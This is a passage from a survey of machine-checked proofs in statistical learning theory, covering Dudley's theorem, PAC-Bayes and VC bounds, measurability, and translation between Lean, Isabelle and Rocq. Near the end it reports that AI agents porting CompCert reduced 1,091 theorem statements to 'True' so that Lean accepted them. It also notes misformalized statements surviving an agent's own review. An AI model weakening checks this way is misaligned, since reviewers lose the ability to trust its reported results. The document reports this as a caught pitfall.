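Sonoda and colleagues rule out such classes by assuming that the parameters have a countable dense subset and that function values vary continuously with the parameter. For linear predictors, the vectors $w$ with rational coordinates form such a subset. If the gap between sample average and expectation is also continuous in $w$, the theorem for countable classes extends from these vectors to all permitted ones.

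Closing the gap requires showing that the sample average and the expectation are both continuous in $w$. The sample average is continuous because $f_w(x)$ is continuous in $w$ for each $x$. The expectation is continuous by dominated convergence, with the bound $b$ as the dominating function. Dominated convergence applies to sequences, so the Lean theorem also assumes that the parameter space is first countable, which makes sequences sufficient to test continuity. These conditions hold in most applications, but Sonoda and colleagues could not find them stated together in any textbook.

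*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) handles measurability differently in its Lean development of about 4,500 lines. It bounds the measure of a measurable set that contains all bad samples, so the bad event itself need not be measurable. This requires no continuity, but it could not simply replace the dense subset in the symmetrization step because it does not give a nonmeasurable supremum an expectation. Measurability is also a problem in the proof of the VC theorem, and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* reports a distinction between Borel and analytic sets that corrects a 2024 paper on this problem.

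### Dudley's entropy integral

For most classes, the Rademacher complexity cannot be calculated as briefly as it can for linear predictors. Dudley's theorem bounds it using covering numbers. The distance between two functions is the root mean square of their differences on the sample, and the covering number $N(u)$ is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every function in the class is within $u$ of at least one of them.

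The proof relies on a bound for finite maxima. If $X_1,\dots,X_N$ are sub-Gaussian with parameter $c$, then for $t>0$

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\max_i X_i}\bigr]\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}[e^{tX_i}]\le Ne^{ct^2/2},$$

so the expected maximum is at most $\ln N/t+ct/2$, and the best $t$ gives $\sqrt{2c\ln N}$. Independence plays no part.

Applying this to a single fine cover would be wasteful. Chaining uses a series of covers, each with half the radius of the one before. It reaches a function from a fixed starting point in steps, from a coarse approximation to ever finer ones. A coarse cover has few members but long steps, and a fine cover has many members but short steps. Adding the bounds for all levels gives a sum that approximates an integral. If no function in the class has a root mean square above $r$ on the sample, Sonoda and colleagues obtain

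$$\widehat R_n\le 4\varepsilon+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^{r/2}\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du$$

for the version of $\widehat R_n$ without the absolute value, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $r/2$.

The theorem's constants are loose. For linear predictors in ten dimensions, with weights and inputs of length at most 1, $N(u)\le(1+2/u)^{10}$. With 10,000 examples, the integral then gives a bound of about 0.30, thirty times the 0.01 from the direct calculation. The theorem is more useful for classes that have no such direct calculation, such as the functions on $[0,1]$ with values in $[0,1]$ and slope at most 1.

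### Gaussian concentration and regression rates

Zhang and colleagues proved a more general form of Dudley's theorem, for any family of random variables whose differences are sub-Gaussian with a parameter that grows with the square of the distance between their indices. Their library, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has about 30,000 lines and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas.

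Its other main tool is Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. Let $X$ be a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables, and let $f$ be a function with $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\|x-y\|$. Then

$$\Pr\bigl[|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)|\ge t\bigr]\le 2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension. The length $\|X\|$ has Lipschitz constant $L=1$, so for $n=10{,}000$ it is close to 100 and differs from its mean by 3 or more with probability at most 2.2%. McDiarmid's inequality cannot give this bound because Gaussian coordinates are unbounded, so changing one can change $\|X\|$ by any amount.

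The proof starts with an inequality for random signs and uses the central limit theorem to carry it over to a single Gaussian variable. A theorem that splits entropy into one term per variable then extends it to $n$ variables. The result is the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(g^2)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(X)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of a function from their library, not Shannon's. The last step, known as Herbst's argument, applies the inequality to $g=e^{\lambda f/2}$. With $M(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda f(X)}]$, this gives

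$$\mathrm{Ent}(e^{\lambda f})\le\frac{\lambda^2L^2}{2}M(\lambda),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\frac{d}{d\lambda}\Bigl(\frac{\ln M(\lambda)}{\lambda}\Bigr)\le\frac{L^2}{2}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, $\ln M(\lambda)/\lambda$ approaches $\mathbb{E}f(X)$. Integrating from 0 shows that $f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $L^2$. A Lipschitz function may not have a gradient everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues first prove the result for smooth approximations with the same $L$.

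They apply these tools to least-squares regression. A Rademacher bound for the whole class typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. But with enough data the fitted function is close to the true one, so the bound only needs to cover functions near the true one. This restriction, called localization, gives faster rates. For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a data matrix of rank $r$, the squared prediction error is of order $\sigma^2r/n$, which is 0.001 when $\sigma=1$, $r=10$ and $n=10{,}000$.

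The printed Lean theorem for this rate is weaker than the textbook version. It states that there are positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ for which the squared error is at most $C_1\sigma^2r/n$ with probability at least $1-e^{-C_2r}$. The statement introduces these constants after the sample size, the inputs and the estimator, so they may depend on all three. For fixed $n$, any estimator, however bad, therefore satisfies the bound with a large enough $C_1$. The proof may well provide constants that work for every $n$, but a user cannot get them from the statement. The more general error bound from which the rate follows has explicit constants, so it is a better starting point for a user who needs an actual rate.

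The formal proof for regression with more variables than examples follows an argument by Bernard Maurey. Any point in the set to be covered is the expectation of a random choice among $2d+1$ points of length at most $R$. The average of $k$ independent choices has an expected squared distance of at most $R^2/k$ from the point, so some list of $k=\lceil R^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ choices has an average within $\varepsilon$ of it. Hence at most $(2d+1)^k$ averages cover the set. The logarithm of this number is $k\ln(2d+1)$, which grows only logarithmically with $d$.

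### How Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code

The library took about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. People chose the proof strategies and split the theorems into lemmas, and the agent wrote most of the Lean proofs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent proved about 15% of the declarations alone, filled in details from a sketch for about 30%, and worked from a full proof in ordinary language for about 40%. The other 15% needed a person to intervene. First attempts failed about 70% of the time with unstructured instructions, and about 15% once each task came with the exact Lean statement, pointers to relevant lemmas and a proof plan.

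They call a successful proof of a misformalized statement the most dangerous kind of failure and list three false statements that survived several rounds of the agent's own review. They say, however, that the agent kept reporting a `sorry` in each case, so Lean never accepted a false theorem. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. One statement lacked a necessary hypothesis limiting how fast covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks. A statement that is true but too weak, like the printed regression rate, is harder to catch this way because it can be proved.

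Sonoda and colleagues worked mostly by hand for more than two years. Early language models gave them Lean 3 code they could not use. From mid-2025, newer models helped with routine steps such as conversions between number types but could not reliably produce whole proofs.

### Priority and shared code

Zhang and colleagues describe their library as the "first comprehensive" Lean 4 formalization of statistical learning theory based on empirical processes, and say they built it from scratch. They describe the Rademacher project by Sonoda and colleagues as limited to simple settings. Sonoda and colleagues claim the first systematic formalization of generalization bounds through Rademacher complexity. They report that Zhang's library started partly from a small amount of existing Lean code, taken from the Rademacher project and from Degenne's project on the central limit theorem, but they regard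 it as an independent development because of its size and different goals.

Both claims of priority can stand if read narrowly. Tassarotti and colleagues had already proved a bound for one infinite class, decision stumps, but the Rademacher project was the first to cover infinite classes in general. That project's Dudley theorem covers only Rademacher complexity, while Zhang and colleagues cover sub-Gaussian processes in general. If the account of the seed code is correct, the "from scratch" claim is not literally true. Some of the ingredients had also been formalized before. The Efron–Stein inequality, the first step in Zhang and colleagues' account of Gaussian concentration, had been in the AFP since 2023.

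The libraries by Sonoda and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both define covering numbers, but the first requires the centres of the balls to belong to the set, while the second allows centres anywhere in the space. Covering the two points $-1$ and $1$ with balls of radius 1 takes two balls under the first definition and one, centred at 0, under the second. Users therefore cannot directly apply lemmas about one definition to the other. StatsMLlib, a newer stand-alone library with 90 modules, also has covering numbers, chaining and suprema over separable spaces, arranged by subject for reuse.

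### A basic PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a predictor that picks a hypothesis at random for each input. The user fixes a distribution $P$ on the hypotheses, called the prior, before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the user chooses any distribution $Q$, called the posterior, which need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound gets looser as the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ grows.

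Take losses in $[0,1]$ and fix $\lambda>0$. For a single hypothesis $h$, Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[e^{\lambda(L_D(h)-L_S(h))}\bigr]\le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same bound holds after averaging over $h$ drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\bigl[e^{\lambda(L_D(h)-L_S(h))}\bigr]\le\frac{e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}}{\delta}.$$

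The half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula that follows from Gibbs' inequality states that $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^g]$. With $g=\lambda(L_D-L_S)$, this yields, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 5, $\lambda=800$ is close to the best choice, and the last two terms add up to 0.02. If the class is finite, $P$ is uniform and $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\ln|H|$, and the best $\lambda$ gives exactly the gap that Bagnall and Stewart derived from the union bound. A prior closer to $Q$ can give a much smaller gap than the uniform one, because the bound depends on the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ and not on the size of the class.

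### Bounds for every sample size

The bound above holds for one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks it after every new example and stops when the result looks good has many chances to hit a misleading sample. FormalSLT contains a PAC-Bayes bound that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, holds simultaneously for every sample size $n\ge 2$ and every permitted posterior.

A simpler bound of the same kind shows how this is possible. Let $\ell_k(h)$ be the loss of $h$ on example $k$, and define

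$$M_n(h)=\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{k=1}^n\bigl(L_D(h)-\ell_k(h)\bigr)-\frac{n\lambda^2}{8}\Bigr).$$

By Hoeffding's lemma, each new example multiplies $M_n(h)$ by a factor with expectation at most 1, whatever came before. $M_n(h)$ is therefore like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets, and so is its average over $h$ drawn from $P$. By Ville's inequality, such wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Outside that event, the same change from $P$ to $Q$ gives, for all $n$ and all $Q$,

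$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

With $\lambda=0.08$ and the earlier numbers, the added terms are 0.11 for 1,000 examples and 0.02 for 10,000, the same as in the bound for a fixed sample size. For a million examples they are still 0.010, while a bound designed for that size would give 0.002. Spreading the initial wealth over several values of $\lambda$ fixes this but adds a small term.

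FormalSLT has a theorem for such a mixture over a countable list of values, for arbitrary measurable hypothesis spaces. Its main bound for independent data also uses the sample variance instead of the worst-case variance, as in Bernstein's inequality, so it needs at least two examples. Other results cover data whose distribution depends on earlier observations. In an early release, FormalSLT 0.1, one of the two main results was still limited to a finite class.

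The developers document the project's limits. The bound for independent data holds at whatever sample size the user stops, but it is not an optional-stopping theorem, which would concern the expected value of a process at the moment of stopping. The result for adaptive data bounds the risk during the monitored period, not in later use. One worked example, a queue with 24 states, assumes a particular model of how the queue changes and does not test that assumption. The developers do not claim to have verified any machine learning system end to end.

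AI agents wrote much of the code. *From Agents to Axioms*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, describes how the project treats the agents' edits as untrusted proposals. An edit is accepted only if Lean compiles it and automatic checks, including `#print axioms`, find nothing forbidden. The version in the paper had 20,080 lines and 412 theorems and lemmas, and the paper claims no new theorem in learning theory.

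Some theory papers now include a guide for comparing the printed results with the Lean statements. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* lists the Lean declaration behind each result and where the formal statement differs from the text. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* does much the same, and notes that its extension to predictors that output lists is newer than the Lean code, which does not cover it.

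We found no PAC-Bayes bound in Isabelle or Rocq, and the survey by Sonoda and colleagues lists none. PAC-Bayes bounds, Rademacher bounds and Dudley's theorem are all graded "in a stand-alone package". FormalSLT has the widest selection, but its tagged release 0.2.0 requires Lean 4.32.2. Some of its newest results are only in the development version, so users who need them have to choose and review a particular commit.

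## VC dimension and the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, up to 2026

A stand-alone Lean package from April 2026 contains a version of the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, which equates learnability with finite VC dimension. This version applies to countable sets of inputs but, as documented that month, not to the real line with its usual events. Mathlib has the combinatorial part of the theory for finite families of sets.

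### Shattering

A hypothesis class shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

Decision stumps, which label every number up to some threshold 1, shatter any single point. They shatter no pair $a<b$, because no threshold labels $a$ 0 and $b$ 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Interval rules, which label the numbers inside some interval 1, shatter any two points. They shatter no three, because any interval containing the outer two also contains the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The class of all finite sets of numbers has infinite VC dimension.

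In a March 2026 copy, Mathlib's *Shattering families* defines shattering for a finite family of finite sets: the family shatters $s$ if every subset of $s$ is the intersection of $s$ with a member. This does not apply directly to thresholds on the real line, which are infinitely many infinite sets. A user can still apply it to a finite sample, by replacing each hypothesis with the set of sample points it labels 1. For a general class, the Lean package *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* has its own definition in *VC Dimension and Shattering*, along with a bridge to Mathlib's:

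```lean
def Shatters (X : Type u) (C : ConceptClass X Bool) (S : Finset X) : Prop :=
  ∀ f : S → Bool, ∃ c ∈ C, ∀ x : S, c x = f x
```

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The growth function $\Pi(m)$ is the largest number of different labellings that a class produces on $m$ points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that a class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$\Pi(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}.$$

For $d=2$ and 10 points, the bound is $1+10+45=56$ labellings out of 1,024. Intervals attain it because they can pick out any of the 55 blocks of consecutive points, or no points. For fixed $d$, the bound grows only like $m^d$, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

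Keskin's Isabelle proof in *Sauer-Shelah Lemma* establishes the slightly stronger result that a finite family $F$ shatters at least as many sets as it has members. The proof splits $F$ at a point $x$ that some members contain and others do not. Let $F_0$ be the members without $x$ and $F_1$ those with it. By induction, $F_0$ shatters at least $|F_0|$ sets and $F_1$ at least $|F_1|$. None of these sets contains $x$, because no member of $F_0$ contains $x$ and every member of $F_1$ does. $F$ shatters every set $B$ that either subfamily shatters, and if both shatter $B$, then $F$ also shatters $B\cup\{x\}$. Hence $F$ shatters at least $|F_0|+|F_1|=|F|$ sets. The lemma follows because a family of VC dimension $d$ shatters only sets of at most $d$ points, which the sum in the lemma counts.

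Keskin's theory is part of the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Sauer Shelah Lemma*. Mathlib also has the lemma, so its grade for finite families is "in a central library".

### The two directions of the theorem

Suppose first that the VC dimension is finite and that some hypothesis in the class is perfect. Draw a sample $S$ of $m$ examples and imagine a second sample $T$ of the same size, as in symmetrization. If a hypothesis with true error above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistake on $S$, it makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes on $T$ with probability at least 1/2, provided that $m\ge 8/\varepsilon$. Now fix the $2m$ points and shuffle them between $S$ and $T$. Only the labels on these points matter, so there are at most $\Pi(2m)$ cases to consider. In each, the chance that all $k$ mistakes land in $T$ is at most $2^{-k}$. The probability that some hypothesis with error above $\varepsilon$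 fits $S$ perfectly is therefore at most

$$2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

If the VC dimension is finite, $\Pi(2m)$ grows polynomially in $m$ and the bound tends to 0. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound shows that 1,161 examples suffice for intervals. For thresholds it gives about 730, compared with 90 from the direct proof by Tassarotti and colleagues, so the general argument asks for more examples than necessary for simple classes.

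For the other direction, suppose that the VC dimension is infinite, and take any learner that uses $m$ examples. The class shatters some set of $2m$ points. Take the uniform distribution on this set and label the points by coin tosses. The learner sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Some fixed labelling therefore gives an expected error of at least 1/4 over the samples. For that labelling, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, however large $m$ is.

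Only the first direction raises a difficult measurability question, because its bad event concerns the existence of a hypothesis in a possibly uncountable class. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, worked out what the agnostic version needs. They call a class well-behaved if each hypothesis is measurable and, for all large enough samples, two suprema over the class are measurable functions: the largest gap between true and sample error, and the largest gap between the errors on two samples. For well-behaved classes, they proved four conditions equivalent: finite VC dimension, uniform convergence of sample errors to true errors, success of every learner that nearly minimizes the sample error, and PAC learnability.

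The theorem's sample-size bound is loose because the proof bounds the expected gap and then applies Markov's inequality, which puts $\delta^2$ in the denominator. For intervals with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 700 million examples. The printed Sauer–Shelah lemma is false because its sum starts at $i=1$. For intervals on ten points, this gives 55, which is too low. The error doesn't affect the theorem's proof, which uses only the weaker, correct bound $(em/d)^d$.

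### What the Lean theorem covers

Dhruv Gupta, of the Indian Institute of Science, wrote *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* using AI-driven proof search under human guidance. The project page lists 21,522 lines and 354 theorems in 53 files, with no `sorry`. The blueprint, also from April 2026, gives 21,728 lines.

According to the listing in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, the main theorem has five parts, which the project calls a "5-way equivalence" although one of them is only an implication:

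| Part | Lean statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| VC characterization | PAC learnable if and only if VC dimension is finite | the agnostic case |
| Compression | VC dimension finite if and only if a compression scheme of finite size exists | whether a scheme can work without side information |
| Rademacher complexity | VC dimension finite if and only if the complexity tends to 0 uniformly over all distributions | how fast |
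| Sample size | a PAC learner needs at least $\lceil(d-1)/2\rceil$ examples if $\varepsilon\le 1/4$ and $\delta\le 1/7$ | how the number grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks; any explicit upper bound |
| Growth function | VC dimension finite if and only if the Sauer–Shelah bound holds for some $d$ and all $m\ge d$ | whether $d$ can be the VC dimension itself |

A compression scheme keeps a few examples from each sample, possibly with side information, and reconstructs a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. For thresholds, the largest example labelled 1 is enough.

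Both directions of the first part have full proofs in the realizable setting, where the target belongs to the class. The definition of `PACLearnable` correctly puts the quantifiers for the learner and the sample size before those for the distribution and the target. The blueprint's prose version lists nine conditions, including agnostic learnability, but that entry has no corresponding definition of agnostic learning. Its link leads to the Lean structure for a learner, which includes neither risk nor a distribution.

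The theorem's biggest restriction is its hypothesis `MeasurableConceptClass`. According to *Measurability Infrastructure for Learning Theory*, this requires every function from inputs to labels to be measurable, not only those in the class, so every set of inputs must be an event. This is harmless for countable inputs, such as images stored in a fixed format. The hypothesis fails for the real line with its Borel sets (the σ-algebra generated by the intervals), because some sets of real numbers are not Borel, yet the page gives that space as an example. A user could declare every set of real numbers an event, but the usual axioms of set theory don't guarantee that the uniform distribution extends to all of them. The theorem as stated in April therefore doesn't imply the Lean 3 result on decision stumps, where protein levels can follow any Borel distribution. Later versions of the package may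 have a weaker hypothesis.

### Statements that prove less than their names suggest

*PAC Learning Theorems*, part of the package's documentation, records mistakes in earlier versions of the theorems. One version of the lower bound only asserted that some number lies below the sample complexity, which 0 satisfies. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem was false because it stated that the class of all functions on a finite set is not learnable, although a learner can memorize a finite set. Another version allowed the distribution to be the zero measure, which made the claim empty.

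Some statements are still weak. The blueprint links the Sauer–Shelah lemma to the general theorem `sauer_shelah`, which states only that the growth function has some bound and is described in its comment as "trivially true". The actual inequality is in a second theorem, for finite classes on finite domains, and in the last part of the main theorem. The lower bound is described in its comment as growing in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$, but the formalized bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For $d=11$ it gives 5 examples at any accuracy, whereas the formula in the comment, $(d-1)/(64\varepsilon)$, gives 16 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

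The theorem `occam_algorithm` has a less visible defect. It assumes a learner whose hypothesis agrees with every example in every possible sample. A sample may contain the same input with both label 0 and label 1, so no such learner exists unless the set of inputs is empty. The theorem is therefore valid but vacuous for any nonempty set of inputs. Fixing it would require restricting the assumption to samples that some hypothesis in the class fits. The conclusion would also need to state that this particular learner succeeds, because it currently states only that the class is learnable, which already follows from finite VC dimension.

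### Borel sets and null sets

The package's most original result concerns the bad event in the first direction, which is the set of sample pairs $(S,T)$ for which some hypothesis has an error rate at least $\varepsilon/2$ higher on $T$ than on $S$. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, reads Krapp and Wirth's condition as requiring such events to be Borel. The proof needs them only to be null-measurable, meaning that each differs from a measurable set only inside a set of probability 0. A null-measurable event has a well-defined probability, which is all that the counting argument uses.

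Many classes meet this weaker condition automatically. Suppose a parameter $\theta$, such as a real number or a vector, determines the hypothesis, and that the label is a measurable function of $\theta$ and the input. The triples $(\theta,S,T)$ in which $\theta$ has the large gap then form a Borel set. The bad event is the projection of this set onto the pairs $(S,T)$. The projection of a Borel set, called an analytic set, is not always Borel, but it is null-measurable for every finite Borel measure. If $\theta$ is the threshold of a spam filter, the theorem covers the filter without a separate argument that rational thresholds are enough. It also covers classes in which one measurable rule assigns each input to one of two other classifiers.

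To separate the two conditions, Gupta takes a set $A$ of real numbers that is analytic but not Borel. His class $C_A$ contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each $a$ in $A$, the function that is 1 only at $a$. Its VC dimension is 1. Let the target be 0 everywhere, let each sample be a single point, $x$ in the first and $y$ in the second, and let $\varepsilon=1$. The bad event is then

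$$\{(x,y) : y\in A,\ x\ne y\}.$$

If this set were Borel, its slice at any $x$ outside $A$ would be Borel too. That slice is $A$ itself, so the bad event is not Borel. The event is still analytic, so its probability is well defined. The same construction with a nonmeasurable set in place of $A$ gives the class on which the Rademacher bound fails.

The printed separation theorem has a flaw that its proof avoids. Gupta's Borel condition ranges over all targets, including nonmeasurable ones, while his weaker condition ranges only over measurable targets. Under these definitions, a class containing only the zero function already separates the two conditions. His proof shows more because it uses a measurable target. The Lean lemma `singleton_badEvent_not_measurable` is the better citation for this stronger result, since it states directly that the bad event for $C_A$ is not Borel.

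The blueprint in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* states that Krapp and Wirth's paper is correct, although the project page describes this work as "correcting" them. Their theorem allows any σ-algebra that contains the finite sets, not only the Borel σ-algebra. If the events are all sets that are null-measurable for every Borel probability measure, $A$ is an event and $C_A$ is well-behaved in their sense. Gupta adds a condition that is easy to check and stays close to the proof. He acknowledges that the facts about analytic sets are classical and that older conditions by Pollard and Dudley already imply similar measurability.

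Gupta also claims that the weaker condition is enough for finite VC dimension to imply PAC learnability. His pen-and-paper argument is sound. His table of Lean names lists theorems for the analytic sets, the parametrized classes and the separation, but none that derives learnability from the weaker condition and finite VC dimension. The main Lean theorem does not prove this claim either, because its hypothesis excludes $C_A$ on the Borel real line.

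Some condition is needed to guarantee that every learner that fits its sample succeeds. The continuum hypothesis, which is independent of the usual axioms, gives a short example. Under it, $[0,1]$ can be ordered so that each number has only countably many predecessors and every nonempty set has a first element. Let the hypotheses be the whole interval and, for each $x$, the set of numbers up to and including $x$ in this order. All of these sets are Borel. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis contains the later of two numbers without the earlier. Suppose the target is the whole interval, the distribution is uniform, and the learner returns the set of numbers up to and including the latest example in this order. This learner fits every sample, but the set it returns is countable, so its true error is always 1.

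*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) proves, without assuming the continuum hypothesis, that such a class and learner exist. The kernel's April documentation lists as an open question whether finite VC dimension and measurable hypotheses guarantee null-measurable bad events. They do not for Borel sets on $[0,1]$, because if the bad events were null-measurable, every learner that fits its sample would succeed.

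### Online and Gold-style learning

Two other models in the package involve no probability, so their theorems are easier to trust. In online learning, an adversary presents one input at a time, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* proves that a learner can keep its number of mistakes below a fixed bound exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest binary tree of questions in which every sequence of answers fits some hypothesis.

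Lean has checked that the class of thresholds on the natural numbers is PAC learnable but not online learnable. The class has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can force any number of mistakes. On seven points, which thresholds can label in eight ways, the adversary asks about the middle point, declares the prediction wrong and repeats this on the half whose labels are still undetermined, which forces three mistakes. The same strategy on $2^n-1$ points forces $n$ mistakes. Online learnability does imply PAC learnability, which has also been proved under the same measurability hypothesis as the main theorem.

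In Gold's model, the learner sees a list of all members of an unknown set and must eventually settle on the right set. The package proves Gold's theorem that no learner can do this for every set in a class that contains all finite subsets of a countable domain and at least one infinite set.

### Review and overlap

Gupta reports that he verified the kernel with comparator, the tool Rothgang recommends for a robust check. Comparator does not test whether a statement is useful, so it would accept `occam_algorithm` as readily as the main theorem. The companion paper is a single-author preprint, and searches found no independent review of the paper or of the package's definitions.

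The overlap with other Lean packages is limited. The project describes the library by Zhang and colleagues as complementary. FormalSLT overlaps more. It has Sauer–Shelah bounds for finite set families and VC-based bounds on how far the error of an empirical risk minimizer can exceed the lowest error in the class. These results cover the quantitative, agnostic side of the first direction, which the kernel's main theorem lacks. FormalSLT's description mentions no converse. Using both in one project would require porting one of them, because the kernel is pinned to a release candidate of Lean 4.29, which is older than the version FormalSLT requires.

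General VC dimension and the realizable-case theorem for countable domains are graded "in a stand-alone package". The full agnostic equivalence, with measurability conditions like Krapp and Wirth's, is graded "not found".

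## Results scattered over several systems and AI provers focused on Lean, 2020 to 2026

Shannon's coding theorems have machine-checked proofs in Rocq, but none turned up in Lean, the language most AI provers use. A prover working in Lean can use one of these theorems only after proving it again or after someone translates it. Even results already in Lean can be hard to combine, because stand-alone packages often require different versions of Lean.

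### Different logics, definitions and libraries

Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types, so a sample of $m$ examples might be a list with the condition that its length is $m$. In Lean, the length can be part of the type. A translator therefore has to change the form of every statement about samples and then find Lean lemmas that fit the new form.

Isabelle/HOL also requires every type to have at least one element, so "if every $x$ has property $P$, then some $x$ has it" is a theorem there. In Lean, this statement is false for an empty type. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, therefore had to assume that his two basic types are non-empty when he ported thirty Isabelle theories about a modal logic argument for the existence of a God-like being. He also had to enable classical reasoning throughout, because Lean's basic logic does not include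 the law of excluded middle.

Those differences took a few lines to fix, but others are more fundamental. The synthetic proofs in Rocq, for example, rest on an assumption that contradicts Lean's standard axioms. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof in Rocq, represents the events of a program that never stops as a coinductive data type, which can hold infinite structures. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a port to Lean, needed another representation because Lean 4.33 allows coinductive predicates but not coinductive data types.

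Differing definitions make theorems hard to transfer even when the logics are compatible. If a program translates an Isabelle theorem about mutual information into Lean, along with everything it depends on, the result is a theorem about Lean copies of Isabelle's real numbers, integrals and mutual information. Someone has to prove that these copies agree with Mathlib's versions before anyone can combine the theorem with Mathlib. Similarly, the HOL4 work on Kolmogorov complexity uses the lambda calculus and the Lean package uses partial recursive functions, so a translator would have to connect the two models of computation.

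### Translation by people, models and agents

One approach is to express proofs from several systems in a shared language. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) lists Dedukti as such a framework and OpenTheory as a package format for the HOL family. More recent projects use language models to translate directly. For *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), models wrote Rocq versions of high-school-level problems from an ordinary-language description and the existing Lean and Isabelle versions. They translated only the statements, and some of the translations may be harder to prove than the originals even though Rocq accepts them.

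Wu and colleagues tested five models on all twelve directions between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. A model had one attempt at each file, and a translation counted as a success only if the target system accepted the whole file. GPT-5.5 did best overall:

| Source files | Statements | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained files with their own definitions | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| Library files on well-known theorems | 15.2% | 5.2% |
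| Competition problems | 30.7% | not tested |
| All files tested | 29.1% | 10.5% |

Differences between libraries hindered translation more than differences between logics. Translations succeeded much less often when a file relied on its own system's lemmas and automation, and only slightly more often when the two systems shared a logical foundation. Statement translations succeeded 17.6% of the time from Lean to Isabelle, but only 4.3% of the time from Isabelle to Lean.

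These rates overstate how often a translation keeps its meaning. Wu and colleagues took 322 competition statements that models had translated into Lean and that Lean had accepted, and searched automatically for a proof that each translation was equivalent to a reference version. The search succeeded for 174, or 54%. Some of the others may be correct, since the search can miss proofs. In 16 cases it derived the translation from the reference but not the reverse, which suggests that the translation is weaker.

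The test did not include agents, which can read error messages and try again, and this can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues report that one expert, directing many agents in parallel, ported the core of CompCert, 149,038 lines of Rocq, to Lean in about six weeks. The port uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction.

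However, an audit of the agents' first translation found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivially provable. Lean had accepted the files, so reviewers found the error only by comparing them with the Rocq source. Wang and colleagues ran the audit before the main proof effort so that the agents would not build thousands of proofs on wrong statements.

Lean cannot be used to prove that the port matches the Rocq original, because the original is outside Lean. Wang and colleagues instead ran both compilers on more than 18,000 programs and compared the intermediate code, which was identical every time. This kind of test is of little use for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, so a reviewer has to compare the statements themselves. Benzmüller wrote a tool for this comparison. It parsed 548 pairs of statements from Isabelle and Lean and found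 the two statements identical in every pair.

Benzmüller's proofs were harder to port from Isabelle to Lean than his statements. They grew from 212 lines to 497 because he had to write out steps that Isabelle's automation finds. Lean's core has no counterpart to Isabelle's sledgehammer, a tool that sends a goal to external automated provers and turns a proof they find into one that Isabelle checks.

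### Why most AI provers write Lean

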